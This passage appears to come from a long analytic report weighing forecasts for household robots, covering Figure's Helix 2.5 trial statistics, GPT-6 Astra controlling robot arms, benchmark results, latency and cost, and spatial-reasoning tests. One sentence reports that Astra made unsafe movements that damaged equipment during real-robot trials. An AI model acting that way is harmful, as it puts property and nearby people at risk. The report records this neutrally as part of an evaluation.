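Adcock and Corey Lynch, who leads Figure's AI work, said in the launch video that the robot had succeeded at least once in every home. This is limited evidence of consistency, because a robot that succeeds only one time in five in a given home still has a 96% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts. The claim makes it unlikely that the robot's success rate was near zero in many of the homes, but it is compatible with a rate of 90% in one home and 25% in another.

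### What Figure's critics said

Two other robot developers criticised the results within days, and 极客公园 reported their objections. Tony Zhao co-founded Sunday Robotics, which is developing a rival home robot called Memo. He pointed out that the robot running Helix 2.5 fails almost half the time, and wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. A home may contain glassware, small children and pets, so people can't leave a robot unattended if it only usually succeeds. A robot that made the bed, folded the towels or tidied up once a day would fail about three days a week at Helix 2.5's average success rate, and three or four times a year at a 99% success rate.

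Sunday had reported a much higher success rate for its own model, ACT-2, which folded garments in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. The two results are not comparable because each of Sunday's trials involved one garment, while each of Figure's towel trials involved four towels in a row, all of which had to end up in the basket. A robot with a 99.1% chance of folding each garment would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, and Helix 2.5's 62% corresponds to about 89% for each towel. Per item, the gap shrinks from 37 points to about 10, although Sunday's robot would still fail only about a twelfth as often. This adjustment is rough because garments differ from towels. A fair test would put both robots in the same unfamiliar homes, with the same laundry and time limits.

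Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the robot motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoids, criticised imitation learning, in which a model learns by copying demonstrations. He praised Figure for publishing its success rates, but argued that they prove the method does not generalise. He defined generalising as working in a new place and working every time, so he concluded that Helix 2.5, which failed in 44% of trials, had not generalised at all.

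极客公园 also says a supporter could reply that Helix 2.5 transferred what it learned from people to a full-size humanoid without new data from each home. According to 腾讯科技, Figure itself calls the result early evidence and says it has not solved the general problem. The robot's behaviour also counts against the idea that it was only replaying memorised movements. In one of the videos 智东西 describes, the robot failed to grasp the last object, then tried again from another angle. In other trials it stepped back to reposition itself or walked round to the far side of the bed.

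The 56% success rate already includes any retries the robot made within the time limit, so these retries are not a reason to discount the failures, contrary to what 爱范儿 suggests. Starting the whole chore again might help, depending on why the robot failed. If failures were pure chance, allowing a second attempt would raise the success rate from 56% to 81%, but if the robot failed because the bed was too close to the wall, it would probably fail again.

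Ensslen's definition combines reliability and generalisation, which a trial can measure separately. A robot's success rate in familiar homes shows how reliable it is, and the difference between that rate and its rate in unfamiliar homes shows how well it generalises. The comparisons with Helix 02 and with the π0.5 model that had learned from the test rooms suggest that generalisation is now a smaller problem than reliability, at least for a few trained chores. Zhao's objection is therefore better supported than Ensslen's. Figure could test both by running its current policies under the same rules in the places where it collected the task-specific data.

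### Results that would separate the forecasts

Figure describes generalisation as a data problem. If it is right, the 56% should rise as Index grows, even if the task-specific data and the size of the model stay the same. How far it should rise depends on the exponent b. If failures follow a power law with no floor, a hundredfold increase in Index would have these effects:

| Exponent b | Full-task success after a hundredfold increase |
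|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% |
| 0.155, Sartor and Thompson's mean for unfamiliar tasks | 79% |
| 0.32 | 90% |
| 0.82 | 99% |

A success rate of 90% or more would strongly favour the fast version of the robot-data forecast, in which recordings of people can replace most robot data. If the rate stayed below 80%, human video would still be helping, but developers would have good reason to spend their next billion dollars elsewhere. The slow version would become more likely if success stalled while only Index grew, then rose above 90% after the robots had collected more data of their own.

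Long chores make these targets harder to reach. To tidy 14 toys successfully 90% of the time, a robot can make at most one uncorrected mistake in about 130 toys. Helix 2.5 makes about one in 16. For 99% success, the limit is one in 1,400. Developers should therefore report the number of steps in a chore as well as the success rate, because otherwise they could raise the score by giving the robot fewer toys.

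The number of chores matters as much as the success rate. 爱范儿's journalist would like to see 10 to 12 chores at 80% to 90%, which would make a limited trial with families more attractive. Wang Xingxing's threshold, 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, is broader. Helix 2.5 did not reach 80% on any of its three chores. But the number of chores can distinguish the forecasts only if developers also report how much task-specific data each one needed. A company with a large budget could reach 12 chores by collecting demonstrations for each one, which would reveal little about the robot's physical reasoning.

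If the fast version of the robot-data forecast is right, each new chore should need fewer robot demonstrations as Index grows. If the general-model forecast is right, a general-purpose model should need almost none. Even a 50% success rate on ten untrained chores, in the same homes and under Figure's rules, would surprise the other camps more than 90% on three trained ones. The simulation forecast would gain support if policies that practised the chores in simulated homes did as well as policies with real demonstrations. *What Matters* proposes a matched comparison that would give the new-architecture forecast its strongest support if the policy that also learned to predict did much better than the other policy in new homes and about as well in familiar ones.

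Success rates for each home would help explain a robot's average. A robot that succeeds in about half of its trials might succeed about half the time in every home, which would suggest that it is clumsy everywhere and needs better grasping, touch or recovery from mistakes. Or it might almost always succeed in half of the homes and almost always fail in the rest. That would point to the homes themselves, and the obvious remedy would be more varied training data. The second robot would also be easier to sell, because a company could find out in one visit whether it worked in a customer's home. Counts from each home would be enough to tell the two patterns apart. With 14 trials per home, the standard deviation of success rates across homes would be about 13 points in the first pattern, from chance alone, and almost 50 in the second.

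A demanding signpost would be an average full-task success rate of 90% on ten chores across 100 homes, with no more than ten homes below 75%. Twenty trials in each home, or 2,000 in total, would give the average a margin of error of about two percentage points if ρ is 0.1. That is about two and a half times as many trials as Figure ran for its two policies combined.

The success rate might instead stay near half as Index grows. Whether that counted against the whole robot-data forecast would depend on how the same policies did in familiar homes. If they also succeeded only half the time there, the plateau would not show a failure to generalise. The next step would be to add corrections from the robots' mistakes, as Xu, Li and colleagues did for folding clothes. If that also worked for housework, it would favour the slow version of the forecast over the fast one.

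If the policies succeeded 95% of the time in familiar homes but still only half the time in new ones, Ensslen would have a much stronger case, because the robots would have learned the chores without being able to do them reliably in other homes. A gap that persisted after the usual remedies for a plateau would be serious evidence against the robot-data forecast. Which rival forecast gained support would depend on what closed the gap: a general-purpose model, practice in simulated homes, or a policy that learned to predict from the same recordings.

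## Robots controlled by general-purpose models

The policies in those homes had learned from recordings of physical work. Since September 2026, researchers have also connected robots to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sells mainly for work done on a computer, and let it choose the robots' movements. If a model like this could do housework, nobody would have to record demonstrations of each chore, and this would be the best evidence yet for the general-model forecast. So far, Astra is much better than specialised robot policies at some tasks, much worse at others, and slow at nearly everything.

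### From camera images to gripper positions

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a control loop for a simulated robot with two arms. Astra starts with an instruction, some facts about the robot, and a description of the task and its scoring. On each turn it also receives three colour images, one from a camera on the robot's head and one from each wrist, along with the position and angle of both grippers. It gets no depth measurements, so it has to judge distances from the images.

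Astra reasons about the scene and then specifies a target position for a gripper. To lower the left gripper by three centimetres, it only has to give a new height. It can also change the angle, open or close the gripper, or move both arms at once. Conventional software checks that the target is within reach, calculates the joint angles needed to get there (inverse kinematics) and plans a path. After the arm has moved, Astra receives new images and the remaining distance between the gripper and its target. It keeps its written notes from earlier turns but only the two latest sets of images, and it has up to 100 turns to finish.

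Astra is the only learned component in this loop, whereas older systems such as SayCan relied on ready-made skills. According to 数智前线, the Tsinghua roboticist Xu Huazhe explained the difference with a cooking example. If asked for tomatoes and scrambled eggs, an older model would plan to open the fridge and take out the eggs, and a trained policy had to work out the movements. Astra can command the arm to move two centimetres to the right, and then a little further forward if it misses.

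Ready-made skills are still useful, especially for robots that walk. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) used Astra to control a Unitree G1 humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot first explored the room, and Astra built a simulated copy from its recordings. Astra could then call skills for walking to a place, picking things up, putting them down and opening drawers. In one demonstration, a person asked for forgotten medicine that was out of view. Astra used stored images to locate the right drawer, and the robot fetched the medicine and handed it over.

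Huh and colleagues say that this took no training data from the kitchen and no additional policy learning. The demonstration was therefore zero-shot for the home but not for the movements, because the robot's skills had been built beforehand. In the drawer skill, for example, the robot lines up with the handle, hooks it and walks backwards. Any count of what the system needed should include the data and engineering that went into such skills. HomeBody is good evidence that a general-purpose model can remember a room and plan a chore in it, which most people who hold the robot-data forecast would accept.

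A general-purpose model can also write a program to control the robot, as in NVIDIA's ASPIRE. After a failed trial, the model reviews the record of what the robot recognised, where it tried to grasp and what it hit, then corrects the program and runs it again. It saves successful corrections in a library for later tasks. With Astra, ASPIRE completed 99% of 80 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, according to 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026). This was part of the overnight result that Jim Fan announced. The VLAs that failed on LIBERO-PRO were tested without this kind of practice and debugging.

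*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared all three arrangements on one real two-armed robot, with 20 fixed scenes in each test. In the simpler test, the robot had to put an object in a container. In the harder one, it had to choose the right object from three and the right container from two.

| How Astra controlled the robot | Simpler test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a program in advance | 60% | 30% |
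| Chose predefined motions from text descriptions | 25% | – |
| Chose each movement directly from images | – | 90% |

The program took one engineer a couple of evenings, whereas a similar one used to take several people months. Goldberg's good old-fashioned engineering therefore takes much less labor, but the program still failed on almost every object with an unusual shape, because nobody had designed it to handle such shapes. Direct control handled them better because Astra could look at each object and adjust. Toropov works for Toloka, a company that sells training data, so he had no obvious interest in finding that a robot could work without such data.

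### Good judgement and poor precision

Zhang and colleagues ran their loop on all 42 tasks in RoboDojo's simulated benchmark, 50 times each, and compared Astra with the 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard. Astra came first. DM0.5 was the best of the specialised policies, and π0.5 was well behind. The figures are full-task success rates:

| Type of task | Astra | DM0.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
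| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 5.5% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 4.6% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 6.9% |

Astra ranks first only because of the open tasks, which specify goals in ways that are new to the policies. Without them, DM0.5 would lead Astra by 23.7% to 20.4%. *RoboDojo* notes that the skills these tasks need appear in the benchmark's training data in other contexts, so the specialised policies probably fail because they cannot interpret the new instructions. Zhang and colleagues also helped Astra by giving it a written description of each task, which the specialised policies did not receive.

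Results on individual tasks differ even more. Astra succeeded 60% of the time at arranging digits into the largest possible number, while no specialised policy reached 5%. It succeeded only 2% of the time at building a tower, against 79% for the best policy, and in one trial it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. In a task from the tile game mahjong, Astra could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's but never completed the task, while the best policy completed it 90% of the time.

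Astra has the same weakness on real robots. Robocurve, a start-up that (according to its Y Combinator profile) builds open-source tools for testing robots, connected Astra to a pair of real arms the day after Astra's release. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Astra often found the piece, gripped its knob and carried it to the slot, then failed over the last few millimetres. With only 20 trials per task, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 75% to 99.9% for the block and 1% to 32% for the puzzle, but they do not overlap.

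Part of this weakness may come from missing sensors. According to 数智前线, when the Tsinghua team gave Astra touch readings and a few demonstrations, its average success on a touch benchmark rose from 76.3% to 93.8%, and its success at pulling out a key rose from 30% to 90%. When the key stuck, Astra could use the touch images from either side of the gripper to identify which way it was jammed. Astra also beat the best published specialised models on two touch benchmarks, by 22.9 and 13.1 percentage points. Few people who hold the robot-data forecast would have expected a general-purpose model to lead on touch, although the demonstrations supplied a little physical data.

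Astra's score on the RoboLab benchmark ranged from 57% to 75%, depending on the software and budget around the model. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra finished 57.1% of trials on a standard budget and 69.2% on a budget ten times as large, while π0.5 scored 28.0%. According to 宋's *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (2026), Astra scored 66.3% in NVIDIA's October study when it produced movements directly and 74.8% when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The best specialised policy in that study scored 51.0%.

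Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Astra was using the camera images to adjust its movements. They changed the conditions in eight pick-up scenes that it had already solved, without explaining the change. Astra succeeded in all eight when the camera images were upside down, and in four when the direction of every coordinate was reversed, so that a command to go left moved the arm right. A policy that had memorised which movement goes with which scene should have failed nearly every time. The samples are tiny, but in one successful trial Astra wrote that its estimate of forward and back had been the wrong way round.

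Demonstrations did not help Astra. Over 340 trials, its success rate fell from 22.9% without a demonstration to 17.9% with one shown in images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% with one described in words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new layout. Generalist's GEN-1.5, which learned from physical recordings, succeeded 59% of the time on new short tasks after a single demonstration. The two tests used different tasks, so their results cannot be compared directly, but the ability to learn a movement from one example may come from physical data and not from general training.

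The team planned to run RoboDojo's official tests on real robots as well, but stopped because Astra kept making unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. Success rates do not measure such accidents, which a household robot has to avoid.

### From GPT-6 to GPT-6.2

With the same software, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 finished 0.88% of its RoboDojo trials, so Astra's 22.5% was about 25 times as high. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, runs a test called Ember-0 in which a real two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks, 30 times each. People label the grasping errors and collisions, and the company uses six identical workstations to even out differences in hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials, and two months later the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

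With 480 trials per model, chance alone cannot explain a gain of 21.6 points. Picking up bread with tongs improved the most, from 10% to 90%, but the other 15 tasks still gained about 18 points on average. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot or spread out a T-shirt in this test. Earlier models failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt. Cloth and rope change shape with every pull, and the model had to track those changes through cameras because the robot had no touch sensors.

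These results weaken the idea that general-purpose models can only pick up rigid objects and put them down. They are less informative about how soon such models will be reliable. The failure rate fell by about 27%, from 80.4% to 58.8%. If failures kept falling by that share with each release, every two months, a model would fail in fewer than 10% of trials after a year (six more releases) and in about 1% after a little over two years (13 releases). Two measurements are a poor basis for this projection, and XDOF expects models to reach the top of the scale before long.

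Blind testing provides some support. Jiafei Duan, a roboticist at the National University of Singapore, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took first place within a day on RoboColosseum's ranking for the SO-101, a cheap robot arm. OpenAI's best-known demonstration used the same kind of arm. Williams recounts that Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at the company, gave Astra an arm costing about $150, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and that by its fifth attempt the painting was good. The demonstration shows that Astra can learn from its own results over several attempts, but on a task that wouldn't matter to someone choosing a robot.

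### Which tasks the delay rules out

XDOF measured an average delay of 15 seconds per decision for GPT-6 Astra and 10.1 seconds for GPT-6.2 Astra. Other teams have recorded longer delays for GPT-6 Astra, including 18.56 seconds in NVIDIA's Astranomy project. According to Xu, Astra's reasoning takes about as long for easy movements as for hard ones. A decision can cover a stretch of movement, but the robot cannot correct its course until the next decision arrives.

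GPT-6.2 Astra's 10.1-second delay does little harm when the scene stays still, as with a block or a half-spread T-shirt on a table, but it rules out tasks in which something moves by itself. An object on a conveyor running at ten centimetres a second travels about a metre in that time. A glass that slips from a gripper ten centimetres above a table lands in about 0.14 seconds, so a robot would need reactions about a hundred times as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's to catch it or tighten its grip in time.

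Walking also requires a faster controller beneath the model. 机器之心 describes an experiment in which Astra set the joint positions of a simulated four-legged robot 50 times per simulated second. The simulator had to pause while Astra computed each decision, and 250 decisions produced about five seconds of walking. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, by the robotics company Galbot (2026), reports a 30-second run that also took 250 decisions, averaging 39.86 seconds each, for a total of more than two and three quarter hours. A good score in a simulator that pauses can hide a delay that would make the real task impossible.

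A robot may be too slow to be worth using even when nothing around it moves. 数智前线 gives the example of a BMW production line where a robot has 37 seconds to load each part, enough time for GPT-6.2 Astra to make three decisions. Chen Boyuan, who argues that robots need their own foundation model, found that GPT-6 might take 40 minutes to an hour to pick up a cup.

The cost varies as widely as the time. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Robocurve's trials cost $0.94 each with Astra and $2.12 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Toropov paid about $5 per trial. At that price, putting away the 14 or so toys in one of Figure's living rooms would cost about $70. A joint report by SenseTime and several partners describes a robot that took more than four hours and $55 to put a pen in a holder.

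The delay fell by a third between the two releases, and at that rate it would reach a tenth of a second in about two years. Developers can also leave the quick movements to a trained policy. Galbot had Astra share control with π0.5, and the pair succeeded in 48% of trials on part of RoboDojo. They used about 12.5 million tokens (the units of text and image data a model processes) per trial, compared with 22.6 million when Astra worked alone. In the SenseTime report, a VLA's success rate was 5.83% when Astra only set its goals and 25.83% when Astra also checked four proposed movements before the robot made one, without any retraining. If robots end up working this way, general-purpose models will make the decisions, policies trained on robot data will handle the quick movements, and neither forecast will have been quite right.

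### What OpenAI has disclosed about robot data

How strongly this evidence supports the general-model forecast depends partly on whether Wang Qian is right that OpenAI trained Astra on robot data. OpenAI had the means to collect robot data itself. According to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), which cites Business Insider, the company began building a data-collection laboratory in San Francisco in February 2025. By January 2026, about 100 people worked there in three shifts, and OpenAI was planning a second site.

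If each of them recorded four usable hours every working day, the laboratory would produce about 100,000 hours a year, five times Ma and colleagues' estimate of the public supply of robot data. OpenAI did not say in its launch post whether it used any of the laboratory's data to train Astra.

OpenAI's account of its plans is some evidence that it did not train Astra specially for robots. The company told Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, that its researchers began the year expecting to make progress by building on models such as Sora, its video generator. They changed their minds after frontier models, including Astra, proved able to control robots directly. OpenAI would have been less surprised if it had designed Astra for this purpose. It could still have added robot recordings to the training data without expecting much from them.

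Claude Fable 5.1 provides better evidence. It put the block in the bowl in 8 of Robocurve's 20 trials, and Robocurve had earlier found that Claude Fable 5 could do simple tasks, sometimes better than open VLAs such as MolmoAct2. Unless Anthropic also trained its models on robot data, general training must be enough for some control. Astra's success with reversed coordinates also suggests this, because it would have learned the wrong directions from ordinary robot recordings. Neither result explains why Astra did much better than Claude at the same task. Training on robot data remains a possible reason.

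Results from later models will be harder to interpret. In November 2026 OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into the group that develops its main models. They may well bring their robot recordings with them. If GPT-7 controls robots much better than GPT-6.2 Astra, supporters of the robot-data forecast will reasonably ask how many hours of robot data it was trained on.

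### Whether the scores support the general-model forecast

Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI now seems to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this view, controlling a robot is one more use of a general-purpose model, like writing legal documents. The reorganisation shows what OpenAI believes, but the company also had a financial reason to close a separate team, because it was under pressure to cut costs after an operating loss of $10.9 billion in one quarter.

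Astra's scores support one part of the forecast. Astra positions a gripper well enough to pick up a block, and it detects when it has missed and tries again. GPT-6.2 Astra can handle tongs and cloth. If OpenAI added little or no robot data, general training teaches a model more about how to move than many robot-data researchers thought. They would have said that general training teaches a model what to do and that only physical data teaches it how to move.

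The scores do not support the claim that general-purpose models will soon provide most of the missing reliability. Astra beat π0.5 on RoboDojo but failed more than three quarters of its trials. GEN-1 reached 99% on three real tasks, though this test was far easier in one respect, because Generalist trained the model for those tasks. Still, a buyer who wants boxes folded today would do better with GEN-1 than with Astra.

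*OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) reports a different objection from Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT: robots on factory floors gather data about their own sites that no general dataset can reproduce. This argument is strong for a company that wants one production line to run without stopping, but weaker for homes, where Astra's ability to cope with an unfamiliar scene matters more and no robot has yet collected much data.

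Others who work on robots have moved towards the general-model forecast. Zhu Zheng, co-founder of a company that builds world models, said in September that language-model companies could very well swallow companies like his, which had only a year or two to establish themselves. Jia Peng, co-founder of another robotics start-up, accepted that Astra understands unfamiliar spaces but expected that such models would not do productive work for another three to five years.

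Some practitioners told 数智前线 that Astra's weaknesses may be temporary, because OpenAI did not optimise it for handling objects and later models could learn from enough data on physical contact. They offer a plausible defence of general-purpose models but concede the main claim of the robot-data forecast. If a very large general model succeeded after training on a very large amount of contact data, it would be a victory for the companies that build such models, but as evidence about what robots need, it would support both forecasts.

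### Results to look for in the next models

The forecasts differ most on four signposts. The thresholds below are judgements, chosen to be well beyond what GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have done:

| Signpost | Latest result | Would favour the general-model forecast | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise contact | 2 of 20 puzzle pieces (GPT-6 Astra) | 18 of 20, with no added contact data in training | Below 10 of 20 after two more major releases |
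| Speed | 10.1 seconds per decision (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Under 0.2 seconds with no loss of success | Quick reactions only when a policy trained on robot data makes the movements |
| Unseen tasks | 41.2% on Ember-0 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Similar success on tasks that nobody has published | Much lower success on such tasks |
| Gains between releases | 21.6 points in two months on Ember-0 | Similar gains in models from several companies | Gains that stop, or that follow the addition of robot data |

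Precise contact is the most informative of the four because specialised policies still lead there and the forecasts disagree about why. The test should include a version with touch sensors. If a new model can fit the puzzle piece into the slot only with touch sensors, the problem was a missing sensor, and the result provides little evidence about training data. Robocurve should also run more than 20 trials, since a model that succeeded in 18 of 20 could have a true success rate as low as 68%.

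A faster model may be hard to count as evidence for one forecast over the other. Developers could record thousands of hours of Astra controlling robots and train a small, quick policy on the successful trials. The policy would depend on physical data, but a general-purpose model would have produced that data without human demonstrations. This would support the general-model forecast about where the skill comes from and the robot-data forecast about how to make it usable.

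Outsiders can learn something from gains between releases even if developers do not disclose their robot data. If several developers' models improved at about the same time on many kinds of robot, including new ones, better general reasoning would be a simpler explanation than all of them having bought robot data.

Published tasks become less useful as tests once developers can practise them. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated test that addresses part of this problem. A model controls a Unitree G1 through ten household and industrial tasks. It practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This measures how well the model learns through practice, which matters more to a household than what it knew beforehand. A harder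 version would keep the tasks secret until practice began. A general-purpose model that learned a secret chore in five attempts and then did it in ten unfamiliar rooms would need no demonstrations from the customer, and its developer could not have collected any for that chore in advance.

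## Spatial reasoning scores compared by training method

Because robot trials are slow, many researchers test physical reasoning with questions about photographs, video or written descriptions. On the best-known of these tests, small models trained on spatial questions beat a general-purpose model more than thirty times their size. General-purpose models are also improving quickly. So far, a high score from either kind of model only loosely predicts how often a robot will finish its task.

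### What the tests ask

VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about videos of real rooms. One type asks for the length in centimetres of the longest side of an object, such as a dishwasher. Others ask how many chairs there are, which object is nearest to the stove, or which turns lead from the bed to the door. Multiple-choice answers are marked right or wrong. A numerical answer earns a tenth of a point for each of ten error tolerances it falls within, from 50% down to 5%. If the dishwasher is 90 centimetres long and the model answers 100, the 11% error is within eight of the tolerances, so the answer earns 0.8.

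Always giving the most common answer to each type of question scores 34.0 out of 100, and people score 79.2. *SSR* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) breaks the human score down by question type. People score 94 to 100 on counting, directions, relative distances, routes and the order in which objects appear, but only 46 to 60 on estimating sizes and distances in units.

MindCube tests whether a model can infer what a few photographs of a scene don't show. A question might show a table from four sides and ask what would be on your left if you stood where the second photograph was taken. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that guessing scores 33.0% and people score 94.5%.

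PIQA is a written test of everyday physics. Each question gives a goal and two ways to reach it. For example, one goal is to lift an egg yolk with an empty plastic bottle, and the options are to squeeze the bottle first and let go once it touches the yolk, or to keep pushing. Guessing scores 50%, and people score about 95%. PIQA is an imperfect test of intuitive physics because the trick may have been in a model's training text, even if the model can't work out what the yolk will do. None of the three tests requires a model to predict the path of a moving object, which is closer to what world models learn to do.

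### The latest scores

Cai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues give these scores for VSI-Bench and MindCube:

| System | VSI-Bench | MindCube |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79.2 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 55.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 52.5 | 70.9 |
| InternVL3.5, 241 billion parameters | 69.5 | – |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 50.4 | 34.5 |
| SenseNova-SI, 8 billion, specialised data | 68.7 | 85.6 |
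| SSR, 7 billion, structured scenes | 73.9 | 63.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro is far more capable than the smallest Qwen3-VL, but it leads by only two points on VSI-Bench, compared with 36 on MindCube. VSI-Bench scores therefore probably depend heavily on whether a model was trained on similar questions. Specialised models have continued to do well on VSI-Bench. In September, *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reported a score of 73.0 for a model with 4 billion parameters, and in November, *SpatialMind* (2026) reported 72.3 for one with 10 billion.

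In October 2026, *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave a different test to 14 models, including the newest frontier models. It used multiple-choice questions about simulated homes, with four options each. On questions about a single image, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1%, Gemini 3 77.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 70.5% and GPT-5 64.7%. On questions that required several images, they scored 74.4%, 71.1%, 68.4% and 63.2%, in the same order. In the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, the error rate of OpenAI's models fell by about half on single images and by 30% on several. This is the steady improvement that the general-model forecast predicts, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how much spatial data Astra was trained on.

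Smaller tests suggest that Astra's ability is uneven. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) used small sets of questions from several benchmarks. Astra got every medium-difficulty direction question from VSI-Bench right, but over three runs it scored 50% on questions about which way an object was facing, while Claude Fable scored 72%. That second set had only six questions, so the difference may not mean much. Other tests have become too easy to be informative. GPT-5.5 has already scored 93.8% on the 80 questions in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*.

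### Training with and without pictures

If models can learn about space by reading, a general-purpose model might need few pictures, let alone robots. In October 2026, Wu, Wu and colleagues tested this with a matched comparison in *More Than Seeing*. They trained 12 models from scratch, two at each of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion parameters active at a time. One model in each pair saw images along with its text. The other read the same text in the same order, including the text that accompanied the images, but received a blank placeholder for each piece of an image.

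All 12 models then took 15 text-only spatial tests, which involved working out relative positions, following routes, finding a way through mazes and planning how to stack blocks. From the smallest model to the largest, the average score rose from 15.4% to 44.3% for models trained with images and from 15.1% to 39.9% for models trained without them. The gain without images was about 86% as large as the gain with them.

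Part of this rise has little to do with spatial reasoning. The smallest model trained with images scored 12% on the spatial questions from PIQA, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. On the full PIQA, which the team ran in a different format, that model scored 68.5% and the largest scored 77.8%. The smallest and largest models trained without images scored 68.3% and 78.6%. Larger models therefore learned somewhat more everyday physics, but the gain was much smaller than the rise from 12% suggests, and training with images made no clear difference.

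The advantage of images is also less certain than the final gap of 4.4 points suggests. Wu and colleagues trained each model only once. They tested the largest pair of models 13 times during training, and the average gap was about two points. The model with images gained 5.6 points between the last two tests, so its final lead may depend partly on when training stopped.

Images helped most consistently with finding objects, following routes and planning. In the block-stacking test, a model has to list every move to build a tower, and a single illegal move makes the plan fail. The largest model succeeded 27.6% of the time with images and 21.0% without. The model without images more often stopped before the tower was finished, while the one with images more often tried to pick up a block that had another on top of it. This suggests that the model with images represented the goal better but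 failed to track the current state.

These results support one claim of the general-model forecast, that spatial reasoning can improve a great deal as a model grows, even without images or robot data. But in a written test, somebody has already turned the scene into a list of objects and relations, which is the advantage of text that Levine described. A robot has to do that from camera images, and knowing that the cup is left of the plate does not tell it where to close the gripper.

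A correct answer can also come from faulty reasoning. Wu and colleagues examined 27 correct answers to eight of the problems and found that only 13 had a consistent derivation. In one case, the largest model got several moves wrong on a route but still named the right destination, so a robot that carried out the same steps would have ended up somewhere else.

### Eight million spatial examples

The company SenseTime tried the opposite approach, keeping the size of the model fixed and adding specialised data. Cai and colleagues started with InternVL3, a general vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on up to eight million examples, most of them spatial questions. They called the result SenseNova-SI. The scores below include MMSI-Bench, whose questions experts wrote by hand:

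| Training examples | VSI-Bench | MindCube | MMSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 41.5 | 28.0 |
| 1 million | 56.3 | 58.8 | 36.0 |
| 2 million | 60.3 | 76.2 | 39.6 |
| 4 million | 62.7 | 83.9 | 41.9 |
| 8 million | 68.7 | 85.6 | 43.3 |
| People | 79.2 | 94.5 | 97.2 |

SenseNova-SI's scores level off at different heights on different benchmarks. Doubling its training data from four to eight million examples added 6.0 points on VSI-Bench, 1.7 on MindCube and 1.4 on MMSI-Bench. At those rates, it would match people on VSI-Bench after two more doublings, but on MMSI-Bench it would need 38 doublings, or about two billion billion examples. Cai and colleagues think that more data alone is unlikely to bring models to human level.

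VSI-Bench and MindCube are also the two tests closest to the training data. The eight million examples include MindCube's own training set, and several of the other datasets use the same collections of scanned rooms as VSI-Bench. The 15-point gain on MMSI-Bench is better evidence of a general skill, because that test's questions follow no template. But SenseNova-SI scored 43.3 on it, slightly below the 45.2 that Gemini 3 Pro scored without SenseTime's data.

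Gains on other tests depended on the starting model. InternVL3 improved by 10 points on BLINK, a test of basic visual perception, and by 11 on 3DSR, which tests three-dimensional relations in ordinary photographs. Qwen3-VL, trained on the same data, fell by 5 points on BLINK and by 1 on 3DSR. Both models lost about 5 points on EmbSpatial, which tests understanding of scenes from the viewpoint of someone acting in them and is therefore the closest of these tests to a robot's situation.

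Training on a narrow set of questions can lower scores on other tests. After training only on VSI-590K, a dataset of questions similar to those in VSI-Bench, InternVL3 scored 64.0 on VSI-Bench, but its MindCube score fell from 41.5 to 26.7, which is worse than guessing. Practice at imagining a scene from another viewpoint transferred better, also raising scores on working out an object's shape from a few images by 46%, whereas practice at relations such as left and right lowered them by 62%. As with recordings of physical work, the variety of training data seems to matter as much as the quantity.

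SenseNova-SI is evidence that the right data can help spatial reasoning more than a larger model does. People who hold the robot-data forecast make the same argument about robots. But SenseTime's examples are questions and answers about images, and producing them didn't require robots to handle objects.

### Writing down where things are

SSR, a model from Huawei, learns to describe a scene as a set of small maps, each a ten-by-ten grid seen from above. In each map, two objects have known positions and the model has to place a third. It places each new object relative to two that are already on a map, so the maps overlap and together give the layout of the whole room. SSR also learns to give the position and size of objects in three dimensions, measured from where the camera started. The full version also receives information from a separate network that estimates the shape of the scene.

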